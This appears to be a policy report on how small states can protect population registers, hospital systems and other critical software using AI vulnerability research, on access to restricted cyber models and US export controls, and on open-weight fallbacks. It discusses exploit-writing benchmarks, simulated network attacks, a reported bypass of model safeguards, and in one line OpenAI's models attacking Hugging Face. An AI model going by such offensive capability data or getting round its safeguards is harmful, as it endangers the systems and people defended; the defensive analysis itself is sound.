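DHIS2, open-source software that many health ministries use to collect and analyse data, is a good example of spillover. Anthropic (2026) lists a DHIS2 flaw, found by its models, that let a logged-in user extract anything in the software's database. NVD's *CVE-2026-55084 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, dates from 21 July, but some of the repaired versions it lists date from 9 June. DHIS2's developers told users that hotfixes would make it easy to stay secure, "provided you keep up to date with the latest patch versions". A ministry needed only to install the update, preferably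 in June rather than six weeks later when the database entry appeared.

Spillover from open-source software depends on maintainers, who are often volunteers. Figures reproduced by Openwall (2026) in May show that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticised the tiny number of patches and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Many of the reports were recent in both months, so the share patched should rise, but most of these discoveries do not yet protect anyone.

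The vendors' work also covers less of the danger than their size suggests. Mosk counts 1,624 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 that attackers had exploited by late October 2026. A country that patched everything from the 13 firms on the day of release would have closed off only the 221 flaws, or 14%, that were in those firms' products. Another 1,265, or 78%, were in products of the thousands of vendors outside all Mosk's comparison groups, from Siemens and Samsung to the makers of website plug-ins. These percentages count a flaw in Windows the same as a flaw in a plug-in, although the two are not equally serious, and some of the vendors outside the comparison groups may have gained access in June.

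None of these counts includes software built for one government, which vendors have less incentive to examine. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations that joined in June come from more than 15 countries and include suppliers to power, water and health services. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which is fifty times the number in a register of two million. It is sensible to start where one repair protects the most people, but a programme that does so will reach a small country's tax system late, if at all. Anthropic plans to add more providers of essential infrastructure, so some of them may gain access through Glasswing.

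The researchers who moved to other code are unlikely to fill this gap either. They chose code that let them publish a finding or earn a bounty, and a closed government system usually offers neither. Among outsiders, attackers have the strongest reason to study a country's population register.

### Ranking systems by what their failure costs

A country has many systems that nobody else examines, and most of them don't matter enough to take up a scarce researcher's time. Raieste and colleagues, in their Estonian doctrine paper of June 2026, offer a three-tier ranking for deciding which do, based mainly on how long the country could cope without a service.

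The top tier, called the Minimum Viable State, can be down for minutes at most. It includes population registers, national identities, court and property registers, control of the electricity grid and water supply, hospital and emergency-line systems, and the core of the payment system. The middle tier can run in a degraded state for hours or days, and includes taxes, benefits, customs, ports, telecom operators and large banks. The bottom tier covers everything else, such as small businesses and the back offices of local government. A country can tolerate one of these failing, but not many at once.

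A function enters the top tier only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten something like life, public order, financial settlement or national trust. Political importance alone does not qualify a function, and a service that can run acceptably in a degraded mode is excluded. Under the doctrine, the state would write the list into law and cap its length, because defending every system to the same standard would leave them all poorly defended. Top-tier systems get continuous independent audits, and the state keeps a register of each system's dependencies and their suppliers.

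One of the doctrine's recommendations is close to a research programme. Raieste and colleagues want states to fund "continuous vulnerability operations", sped up by AI, for the top tier, or at least for the services that digital trust depends on, such as identity, signatures and registers.

The ranking has two weaknesses as a guide to research. It would put Costa Rica's tax and customs platforms in the middle tier, despite the losses their shutdown caused in 2022. An outage that a service can manage for a day may do great damage if attackers prolong it for weeks. Tolerance for outages is also a poor measure of the harm from theft. A tax system may keep running after someone copies a whole population's records, but no backup will make those records secret again. A government should probably move a system up the list when its data would be impossible to replace or dangerous in foreign hands.

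Researchers elsewhere may also be examining the software a country places in its top tier. In 2017 a team led from a Czech university found a flaw in the chips of Estonia's identity cards, which came from a foreign manufacturer with many other customers. Estonia did not have to find the flaw itself, but it alone could decide what to do about its cards, and it suspended the certificates on some 750,000 of them. According to Raieste and colleagues, the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove who they were.

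### Sorting five systems

A country has to weigh the harm a failure would cause together with who else examines the software and who can repair it. This assessment gives very different results for five common kinds of system.

| System | Who else examines it | Who can repair it | What failure costs | What to examine at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common web browser | Its maker and researchers worldwide | Its maker | A way into many computers, though users can switch browsers | Whether updates reach every machine |
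| Open-source library in public services | Anyone, but sometimes hardly anyone | Its maintainers, or a user who contributes a fix | As much as the most important service that uses it | The library, if few large users share it |
| Population register | Probably nobody who would report a flaw | The state or its contractor | Identity checks and the services that rely on them stop within minutes | The code written for it |
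| Water-plant controller | Its manufacturer and some specialists | Its manufacturer, though the plant can isolate it | Unsafe water or none | How the plant has connected and configured it |
| Local vendor's hospital system | Perhaps an agency in another country that uses it | The vendor | Delayed or wrong treatment | The whole product |

The browser is the clearest case for relying on the vendor. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. In a hypothetical case, a national team might find 20 browser flaws in a year, of which Mozilla would soon have found 18 anyway. The team would have added only two repairs, compared with nearly 20 if it had found the same number of flaws in its own country's population register. The overlap is likely to be large for any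 product that its maker searches with a frontier model.

Libraries need more judgement, because the category includes software with millions of users and software with a dozen. In a Swiss pilot, the national cyber agency (NCSC) and the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) tested TYPO3, which runs websites, and QGIS, which makes maps. According to the NCSC's *Pilot project for testing security vulnerabilities in open source software* (2025), they found flaws in both, which the developers have since fixed. Anthropic's models later found another flaw in TYPO3, in the part that removes dangerous code from web pages. So the Swiss work improved the software but did not find all its flaws, and others are now examining it too.

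X-Road is software for exchanging data between government databases. NIIS, the non-profit association that develops it, has Estonia, Finland and Iceland as members and the Faroe Islands and Åland as partners. No large state has the same stake in X-Road, so these countries should assume they will have to look for its vulnerabilities themselves. They can divide the work, since a fix for one protects the rest.

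Much of the code in a population register is usually shared software. The register might run on Linux, store its records in the PostgreSQL database and encrypt its connections with OpenSSL. Anthropic's list includes flaws in all three, so spillover covers much of this shared software. That leaves the code written for the state, including the rules about which officials may see or change which records. A mistake in those rules doesn't make a program crash, but the doubling of such flaws in Mosk's data suggests that AI can help to find them. Somebody who knows the country's law still has to say what the rules should be.

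The state can also repair its own register without waiting for anyone if its contract gives it the source code and the right to change that code. Anthropic says users of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model, largely because companies were fixing their own code instead of reporting flaws to volunteers.

The country has little control over repairs to the water-plant controller. Outsiders examine some of the components in such equipment, and Anthropic's list includes a serious flaw in open62541, an open-source library that industrial machines use to communicate. If a national team found another flaw, it would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, and then for the plant to stop long enough to install the update. The team can do more about weaknesses that no manufacturer sees, such as a maintenance connection that someone left open to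 the internet. It can test for these on a copy of the installation and have the plant close them the same week. Reading the controller's own code becomes a priority only if the model is rare or its maker has gone out of business.

Hospital software offers the best evidence that national examination finds flaws others have missed. Swissinfo's *Report finds serious security flaws in Swiss hospital information systems* reports that NTC tested three systems and found over 40 medium to severe flaws, and that obsolete designs were especially vulnerable. The testers needed help from the people who run such systems, and NTC's *Rapport sommaire SIC* (2025) thanks seven hospital and clinic groups as well as the federal cyber agency. According to heise online's *BSI study*, Germany's federal security agency commissioned tests of two widely used hospital systems, and the tests found "significant vulnerabilities"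 in both, including insecure transmission of data.

These tests also show that foreign agencies examine some of these products. A small country whose hospitals use a system sold in Switzerland or Germany should first ask those agencies what they found and which version they tested, since asking costs almost nothing. If only its own hospitals use the product, the country has no foreign agency to ask.

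A country with one small team would therefore do best to start with the population register and the local hospital system. If the state already holds the register's code, the team can examine it first, because it doesn't need a vendor's permission. Access to the hospital system takes longer to arrange, so the country should start negotiating with the vendor at the same time.

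## Getting access to restricted AI models and keeping it

A team that wants to look for security flaws in its country's population register can start with a public model, since OpenAI's standard service allows code review and patching. But proving that a suspected flaw is real often means writing an exploit, which public models normally refuse to do. The team then needs a restricted model, which it can get only if the developer approves and the US government does not object.

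### The developers' programmes

Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing. By early June 2026 it had shared Claude Mythos Preview with its launch partners, US government agencies and more than 40 organisations it did not name, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). But the US government refused when Anthropic first asked to add partners, according to The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

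OpenAI takes applications for its programme, now called Daybreak Access, which has had two tiers since August. Under Daybreak Blue, general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as checking suspected flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, and lets users develop exploits and attack a system with its owner's permission.

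The Blue and Red tiers differ most on exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes a filter around the model, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests.

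GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on another test, which involved finding and writing up flaws in a body of code. GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too brief. A team that mostly reads its own government's code may therefore lose little by having only Blue. But it would need Red, or someone who can write exploits by hand, to convince a sceptical vendor that a flaw is serious.

Blue users also get less help from the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network, and several other recent models keep their standard safeguards in Blue. OpenAI plans to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue but has given no date.

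Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Only organisations can get Red, and they need further approval to use the newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI asks applicants about their security capabilities and planned work. It also considers whether an applicant could strengthen security for others, which should help a national response team's application. Paying for the service does not guarantee approval.

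The first question on OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government body or works for one. In April, government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By late May, OpenAI had a separate track for them, Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC). DigitalToday reported from a briefing in Seoul that GTAC members would always get the latest security models and would each negotiate a price with OpenAI's sales team.

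American public bodies have firmer terms than the governments of small countries, which have to apply for access to Blue. Under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body gets Blue at half price until the end of 2028.

Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share their access. A national team could test a hospital system with the vendor's permission, but it could not let the hospital's staff use its account. The ban on sharing access could also cause problems for a laboratory run by several countries, unless the contract names all of them as users.

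Countries without approval can still use the restricted models indirectly, through security companies that build them into their own products, as described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). By September there were more than 35 such products and services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). These may suit a hospital that wants its network monitored, but a standard product is less likely to cover the code of one country's land register.

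### What happens to the code

A team that uses a restricted model to examine the population register normally has to send the register's code to an American company. The model's answers may then amount to a list of unrepaired flaws that someone could use to break into the register.

OpenAI can still store this material after approving a customer for Daybreak, unless the customer separately arranges an option called zero data retention. In May, OpenAI said it already kept processed data inside South Korea for customers there, and that it stored nothing for some customers. It also does not train its models on what business customers submit through ChatGPT Enterprise. A government should get each of these promises in writing for the service it uses.

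Keeping the data in the country solves only part of the problem, because an American company has to obey American law wherever its servers are. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it. Debate about restricted models has mostly concerned the risk of being cut off, but being watched may be just as serious a risk for a state that submits the code that runs its own registers.

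The state's own rules can also prevent access. Mous (2026) reports in *Sweden blocks ChatGPT and Claude over security risks* that Sweden blocked both chatbots in government offices in October over information security, while still allowing approved AI tools. That decision covered ordinary chatbots, but a ministry that will not let staff paste a memo into one is unlikely to let them upload a register's source code to a restricted model without a specific legal basis. Drafting that legal basis can take longer than getting the developer's approval.

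Liability is another matter to settle early. If someone misuses the login details and a third party sues, the contract makes the customer cover OpenAI's costs, without limit. Governments whose law forbids such a promise are exempt, but a private institute working for the state might not be, and a single claim could bankrupt it.

### Which countries have access

Britain's AISI had access to Mythos Preview in time to publish its test results in April. It got access so that it could evaluate the model, a narrower purpose than searching government systems for flaws.

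The European Union waited longer for access to Mythos. In mid-May OpenAI offered European authorities and security specialists its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, but the EU still had no comparable access to Mythos, according to Computerworld's *EU får adgang til OpenAI's nye cyber-værktøj* (2026). After talks, Anthropic had offered the EU access by early June. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is now one of OpenAI's partners.

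NATO's case began with talks about AI for general office use, not a restricted security model. Early in 2026, Techzine reported that OpenAI was considering supplying the models behind ChatGPT for the alliance's unclassified networks. The talks could still have ended without a deal.

Ukraine reached an agreement with OpenAI on 23 September. Its officials plan to use the models to respond to incidents, sort warnings, list the systems they run, analyse code and confirm flaws. The Ukrainian consul general in San Francisco said the main gain was speed, since people now have to search thousands of log entries for the few that matter. Ukraine will probably receive much less subsidised use than the figure of more than $1 billion given in CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (2026), because OpenAI had announced a worldwide fund of $1 billion three weeks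 earlier, starting with the United States.

Iceland's government announced on 4 November that two of its agencies had received a specialised OpenAI model through GTAC (Teige, 2026, *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense*). The agencies are CERT-IS, the national response team, and Umbra, the government's IT service centre. Umbra's *Certificate of Registration* under an information security standard covers hosting, networks and the running of Microsoft 365. Pairing them makes sense because Umbra can fix much of what it finds on the systems it runs.

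### Skill, alliance or need

Ukraine's need was among the greatest, but other countries joined the government track first. Russian hackers shut down part of Ukraine's power grid in 2015, and the country now faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year. South Korea and Japan joined in May, after the United States and Canada, and Ukraine reached its agreement four months later.

Alliance with the United States fits the order of access better. OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes countries on its security model in April. In a later statement on its national security work, it listed partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, and described a separate one with Britain. Every country on that list has a defence treaty with the United States, and so does Iceland, a NATO member.

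Most of these countries also have strong cyber agencies, so the list cannot show whether alliance or skill mattered more. Iceland helps to separate the two because it has only about 400,000 people. Its response team, CERT-IS, is accredited, dates from 2013 and belongs to the foreign ministry, according to *CERT-IS (IS)*, its entry in Trusted Introducer's register of response teams. Under its governing regulation, *Reglugerð um netöryggissveit (CERT-IS)* (2026), the team works to prevent attacks, limit their damage and support a quick response. Its legal basis includes Iceland's Defence Act.

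These are the duties of a response team, so OpenAI does not seem to have required an established research group. That counts against the claim that only highly capable states get access. But Iceland had two organised bodies that could fill in the application, answer questions about their security and take responsibility for the account. A country without such bodies might fail the vetting or never apply. The threshold looks low enough for many small states to meet, at least if they are American allies.

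A skilled country outside the American alliances would be a better test of whether skill or alliance membership matters for access. Switzerland and Singapore are both such countries, and neither is on OpenAI's list.

No country in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands is in OpenAI's programme either. A country may be missing because OpenAI refused it, because it is still waiting or because it never applied, and each case calls for a different remedy. In early June, Chatham House described most of the world as excluded and reported fears that most governments and central banks would come to depend on US firms for their security. Since then, OpenAI has widened its programme and Anthropic has added organisations in more than 15 countries. A government that has never applied should do so before concluding that it cannot get access.

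Iceland had its own reasons to want a better model. According to Stefánsson (2026), in *Telja gervigreind hafa verið beitt í þróaðri netárás*, the security firm Syndis was investigating an attack in July that it called one of the most complex it had ever examined, and it believed the attackers had used AI. On 25 November, Reykjavík found intruders in part of its network. *Iceland Activates Its Cyber Crisis Plan* (Teige, 2026) reports that the city took several systems offline to protect data. The government had announced its access to the model only three weeks before the intrusion was found, which is too short a time to judge the model by.

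### The withdrawal of June 2026

The longest interruption so far began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular item, without issuing a general rule. This one applied to foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the safeguards were robust compared with those on other available models.

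The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a government could not have kept its access by sending a team to work there. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for Americans too. Companies that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Otherwise, only approved American institutions could use it. On 1 July international access to Fable, the more widely used of the two models, returned with tighter safeguards.

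Foreign users therefore lost access to Fable for 19 days. A trusted partner lost access to Mythos for two weeks, and a foreign user not on the list had no date to plan around. Nineteen days is a long time for a team using a model to decide which of several hundred reported flaws to fix first, because exploits now often appear within five days.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model, rather than chips or a model's files. Foreign customers using American software over the internet had not generally counted as receiving an export. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because Anthropic had obeyed an order rather than failed to deliver. Standard plans for supplier failure did not cover this either, since they assume the supplier can fix the fault.

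The Commerce Department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 was clearer because it sorted countries into three groups and gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. Some allies in the middle group were angry, but they could look up which group they were in. The Trump administration withdrew that framework in May 2025 and did not replace it.

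### American review since June

Under an executive order President Trump signed in early June, developers can volunteer their models for 30 days of US government testing before release. The government has also influenced who gets access to them. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, reported in early July that the White House was controlling access to GPT-5.6, starting with a small number of approved American organisations. OpenAI has since released the model to ordinary customers. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

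Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, expected the US to end up with an informal licensing regime that had no consistent rules. By October, Lawfare, a national security law publication, was describing the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A small country that applies for a restricted model may therefore need the US government's consent without being able to read its criteria.

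### Four ways to negotiate

Chatham House considers aligning closely with the United States or China, where a country might offer public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for models or computing infrastructure. This can bring real benefits, and the next leap in capability is likely to come from one of those two countries. But alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Under the June letter, Britain and France initially got no better treatment than anyone else, and China could restrict its companies' future models in the same way. Chatham House also sees only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and being well defended, so a country might give up cheap electricity for years without anyone examining its water system.

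Chatham House prefers that middle powers coordinate through an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. Members could share warnings, support each other with response teams and negotiate as a bloc. They would appeal to the interest they share with developers in keeping customers' trust and avoiding a disaster that spreads across many systems.

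A small country gains more from joining a bloc than a large one does, because it has so little bargaining power alone. But blocs have a mixed record on getting access quickly. AISI was publishing results on Mythos while the EU, a far larger customer, was still asking for access. A bloc may also get access only for its central body, not for its members. Under Daybreak's normal rules, ENISA could not simply lend its account to the response team of Malta or Latvia, so members would have to negotiate from the start for named users in each country.

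Two Australian institutes give priority to securing access to frontier models. One of them, the United States Studies Centre, argues that a country should not try to build its own, because training one will soon cost more than a billion dollars. It notes that France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have spent billions on domestic AI without matching the leaders. It wants Australia to press for priority access for trusted allies, or for a system that reserves the most powerful models for security agencies and vetted defenders. If officials feared that users could get around a model's safeguards, independent experts would examine the evidence before anyone blocked the model.

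This advice is sound about training, but Australia has more to bargain with than most, and it still waited two months for Mythos Preview. The Strategist's commentary recommends that Australia use its critical minerals and computing infrastructure to make other countries need it, but many small states have neither. It also argues that producer states have a reason to hold back models, because a government that spies on its rivals does not want to give them a tool for fixing the vulnerabilities it exploits. The United States sold Australia the F-35 fighter but not the F-22, and it could treat AI models the same way.

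In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm proposes making AI security institutes responsible for getting access, because they already deal directly with developers and their staff understand the models. Grimm recommends Britain's AISI as the template because it can hire foreigners and pay more than other parts of the British government. Grimm warns against the example of the EU's AI Office, which has rigid pay scales and takes months to hire. Once an institute has earned the developers' trust, Grimm hopes it can also obtain models for its country's security agencies. These models would run on domestic computers with no outside connection, and the developer would update them within weeks of each release.

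Such an arrangement would have survived the June withdrawal much better than an online account. It would be hard to get, because the developer would have to send its most valuable files abroad and the US government would have to allow that. Grimm compares it with Britain's Trident missiles, which Britain controls but the United States helps to maintain. The Trident arrangement took decades of close military cooperation, which few small countries have.

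A small country would do better to offer developers a test that nobody else can run than to repeat AISI's tests. Estonia and Iceland could measure how well a model finds flaws in X-Road, the data-exchange software they share, or whether the model's safeguards hold when someone asks in Estonian or Icelandic for a cyberattack. Two or three good specialists could do this, and the developer would learn something it could not easily find out itself.

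A country can combine these strategies. It probably makes sense for a small American ally to apply to OpenAI's government track now, since Iceland has shown that the track is open, and to join its neighbours in seeking better terms later. A country outside the alliances has more reason to begin with a group, or with a security company whose product includes a restricted model.

### Terms worth asking for

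Some of the terms a country needs are in the developer's gift, but only the US government can grant others.

| Term | Who can grant it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawal | The developer for its own decisions, the US government for its orders | Give a team time to finish urgent work and save its results |
| Published criteria | The US government | Let a country see in advance whether it qualifies |
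| A standing exemption for defenders | The US government | Keep response teams working while officials restrict everyone else |
| Named users, including contractors and partner countries | The developer, with US consent | Allow a shared laboratory to operate |
| No storage of submitted code | The developer | Reduce the damage if someone breaks into the developer's systems |
| New models at release | The developer, after any US review | Stop defenders from falling behind attackers |

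Developers can give notice when they choose to withdraw a model. OpenAI has told users that it will remove one of its older security models on 1 February 2027. It cannot promise notice of a government order that takes effect at once, but it could promise to apply for a licence on the customer's behalf the same day and to keep the customer's past results available. A team could also save every finding on its own computers as it works, so that it doesn't rely on OpenAI to keep them available.

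The exemption is probably the most valuable term to seek from Washington and the easiest to justify. On 26 June the Commerce Department showed that it could exempt trusted partners, so a small country would only be asking to join such a list before the next order instead of two weeks after it. The exemption would cover very few users. The country's diplomats could also point to GPS. The United States kept the power to deny it to others in a crisis, and Europe, although an ally, spent billions on its own system.

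## Preparing to work without foreign AI services

A small country cannot afford its own frontier model the way Europe could afford its own satellites. It can, however, run a weaker model on its own computers as a fallback in case a foreign supplier stops its service, as Anthropic had to in June 2026.

### What a fallback consists of

A fallback starts with a copy of an open-weight model's files, which hold its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The copy should be inside the country because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, a distribution channel can close as easily as access to a running model. The team should store the licence with the files. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes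 simulated network attack* notes that K3 came with a custom licence that lets others run it on their own infrastructure.

The computers needed to run the model cost far more than the disk needed to store it. A model this large needs many accelerators, the specialised chips that do its arithmetic, and Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more. The country also needs people who can connect the model to the team's tools, adjust its instructions and test it on flaws they already know about. At least two people should be able to do this, so that the fallback still works when one of them is away.

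The team also has to practise switching. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus one open-weight model. They also recommend testing the switch regularly for any work that security depends on.

The fallback can also be useful in ordinary times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting as a benefit of open weights, because the developer receives no data and cannot change or retire the model. A team could use the model every day on code that it may not send abroad, such as the code of the population register.

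### Why a small country cannot train a frontier model

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as the standard unit of computing for frontier AI in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts, roughly thirty times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model, and few small countries have such researchers to hire.

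The cost also keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. Suppose a run costs $500 million when a parliament approves the money. If costs kept growing at the same rate, leading developers would be spending about $2.9 billion on a run two years later, when the country's model is ready. Better algorithms meanwhile halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so by then another developer could match the country's model with an eighth of the computing. If developers keep releasing open-weight models, the country might soon be able to download one just as good.

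Training a model somewhat below the frontier costs much less. Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model on 3,800 GPUs in Europe. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price per GPU, those would cost $114–190 million. This is still a lot for a country that struggles to pay ten researchers, but it could instead download Mistral's model, which is available to anyone.

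Woodward and Rogoyski describe four forms of sovereignty that states without frontier capability can achieve. They give the costs only as orders of magnitude.

| Form | What it involves | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic computers serving open-weight or licensed models to government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws a model |
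| Control of data and governance | National control of training and operational data, with legal power to audit systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to national languages and priority subjects | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing of models, and training for people to run and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or use what is available |

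These prices seem to suit a middle power better than a small country. At $100,000 a person, $20 million a year would pay for 200 specialists, more than many small countries could find. The table's price for running models at home is high because it covers computers for the whole government and its essential services, and one research team needs far less.

### How good the open-weight models are

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July. One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. K3 scored 32% (CAISI, 2026). The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed to run code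 of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The comparison probably makes K3 look worse than it would be for a small country's team. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary foreign customer cannot do. V8 is also browser code, which such a team can leave to others. Exploiting a missing permission check in a land register usually takes less skill than exploiting a memory error in a browser. Even so, a person has to finish any exploit that K3 cannot.

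Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. It came out in October, and its files followed in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small network with antivirus software and signed traffic, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. When the attack had to start from outside a similar network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, though it came within two steps of the end. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

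OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had solved the third range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, but K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed in all 12 attempts. The fallback was therefore only about four and a half months behind Mythos 5, but well short of the current frontier.

Other estimates of the delay are similar. In July AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model.

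AISI did not test whether K3.1 Pro can develop exploits, but Moonshot did. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from the training data before releasing the model's files. On Moonshot's own benchmark, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The tasks cover recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a hint, so the scores are not comparable with K3's 32% on ExploitBench.

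The loss is small, but it shows that a developer can weaken an open-weight model for defenders as well as attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the change to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. If Moonshot cuts more hacking ability from the next model, a country may want to keep using the old one.

Mistral Large 4 has been tested on work closer to what a defender does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines three benchmarks into an index of how well AI agents find and fix vulnerabilities. Mistral reports that its model scores 51% and says it leads open-weight models in defensive security, but two of the six other models in Mistral's chart score higher, at 56% and 57%. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) finds that Artificial Analysis's tests support Mistral's claims about security but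 show weaknesses in programming. A team that wants the model to write patches as well as find flaws should test it on both tasks.

### Work that a weaker model can do

Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work does not need a frontier model, including sorting logs, writing rules to detect intruders, deciding which patches to install first, and reviewing code. The AI platform Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

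Sorting logs and ranking patches are the clearest examples of tasks that don't need the most capable model. Once a model can reliably pick out the few log entries that a person should read, a more capable one adds little. Ranking patches depends mostly on knowing which systems the country runs and which of them face the internet, and that information comes from the national inventory, whichever model is used.

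A weaker model can do only part of the work of reviewing code. It can find familiar mistakes, such as a password stored in the code or a web form that passes commands to the database. A flaw that depends on how three modules interact is harder to find, and the best models probably have a larger advantage there. Their advantage also matters when a team has to prove that a flaw is exploitable, or test a well-defended network as a skilled intruder would.

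A team can partly make up for a weaker model by running it more often. If a model has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, and the runs are independent, five runs have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of finding it. That is higher than the 60% chance a better model might have in a single run. The extra runs cost only electricity if the computers would otherwise be idle overnight. But runs of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so they are not fully independent. Repetition also does not help with a task the model cannot do at all; K3.1 Pro, for example, failed Zero Energy 12 times.

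Adapting a weaker model also takes time. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, an essay from June 2026, warns that bringing such a model to the required standard needs expensive expertise and sometimes isn't worth it. The essay also describes a useful arrangement in which a frontier model assigns tasks to cheaper models and checks their work. If the foreign supplier withdrew its service, the checking would stop, and a national team would need its own people or a second open-weight model to take it over.

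### Whether a lag of a few months matters

The essay's main argument is that a few months can be decisive in security. Defenders with a better model can find and repair flaws before attackers can find them with weaker models. They lose this lead if they have to use a weaker model too.

Suppose open-weight models learn to find a certain kind of flaw five months after frontier models do, and a team needs two months to search a system and repair it. With the frontier model, the team finishes three months before attackers can start. With only the open-weight model, the team starts five months later, on the same day as the attackers, and the system is exposed for the two months the work takes.

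This is a strong argument against relying on open-weight models alone. It applies most to open-source software, where attackers and defenders can read the same code. With a population register, the state has the source code, while attackers usually see only the running service. A defender with an equally good model therefore still has an advantage, unless somebody steals the code.

The damage also depends on how long the interruption lasts. In the example, losing the frontier model for 19 days would shorten the team's lead from about 13 weeks to about 10, even if the team did no work in the meantime. The flaws it had already found and repaired would stay repaired. A year-long ban would do much more damage, because new kinds of flaw would keep coming within attackers' reach and the team would have no lead on any of them. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly call a trailing capability "a floor,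 not parity".

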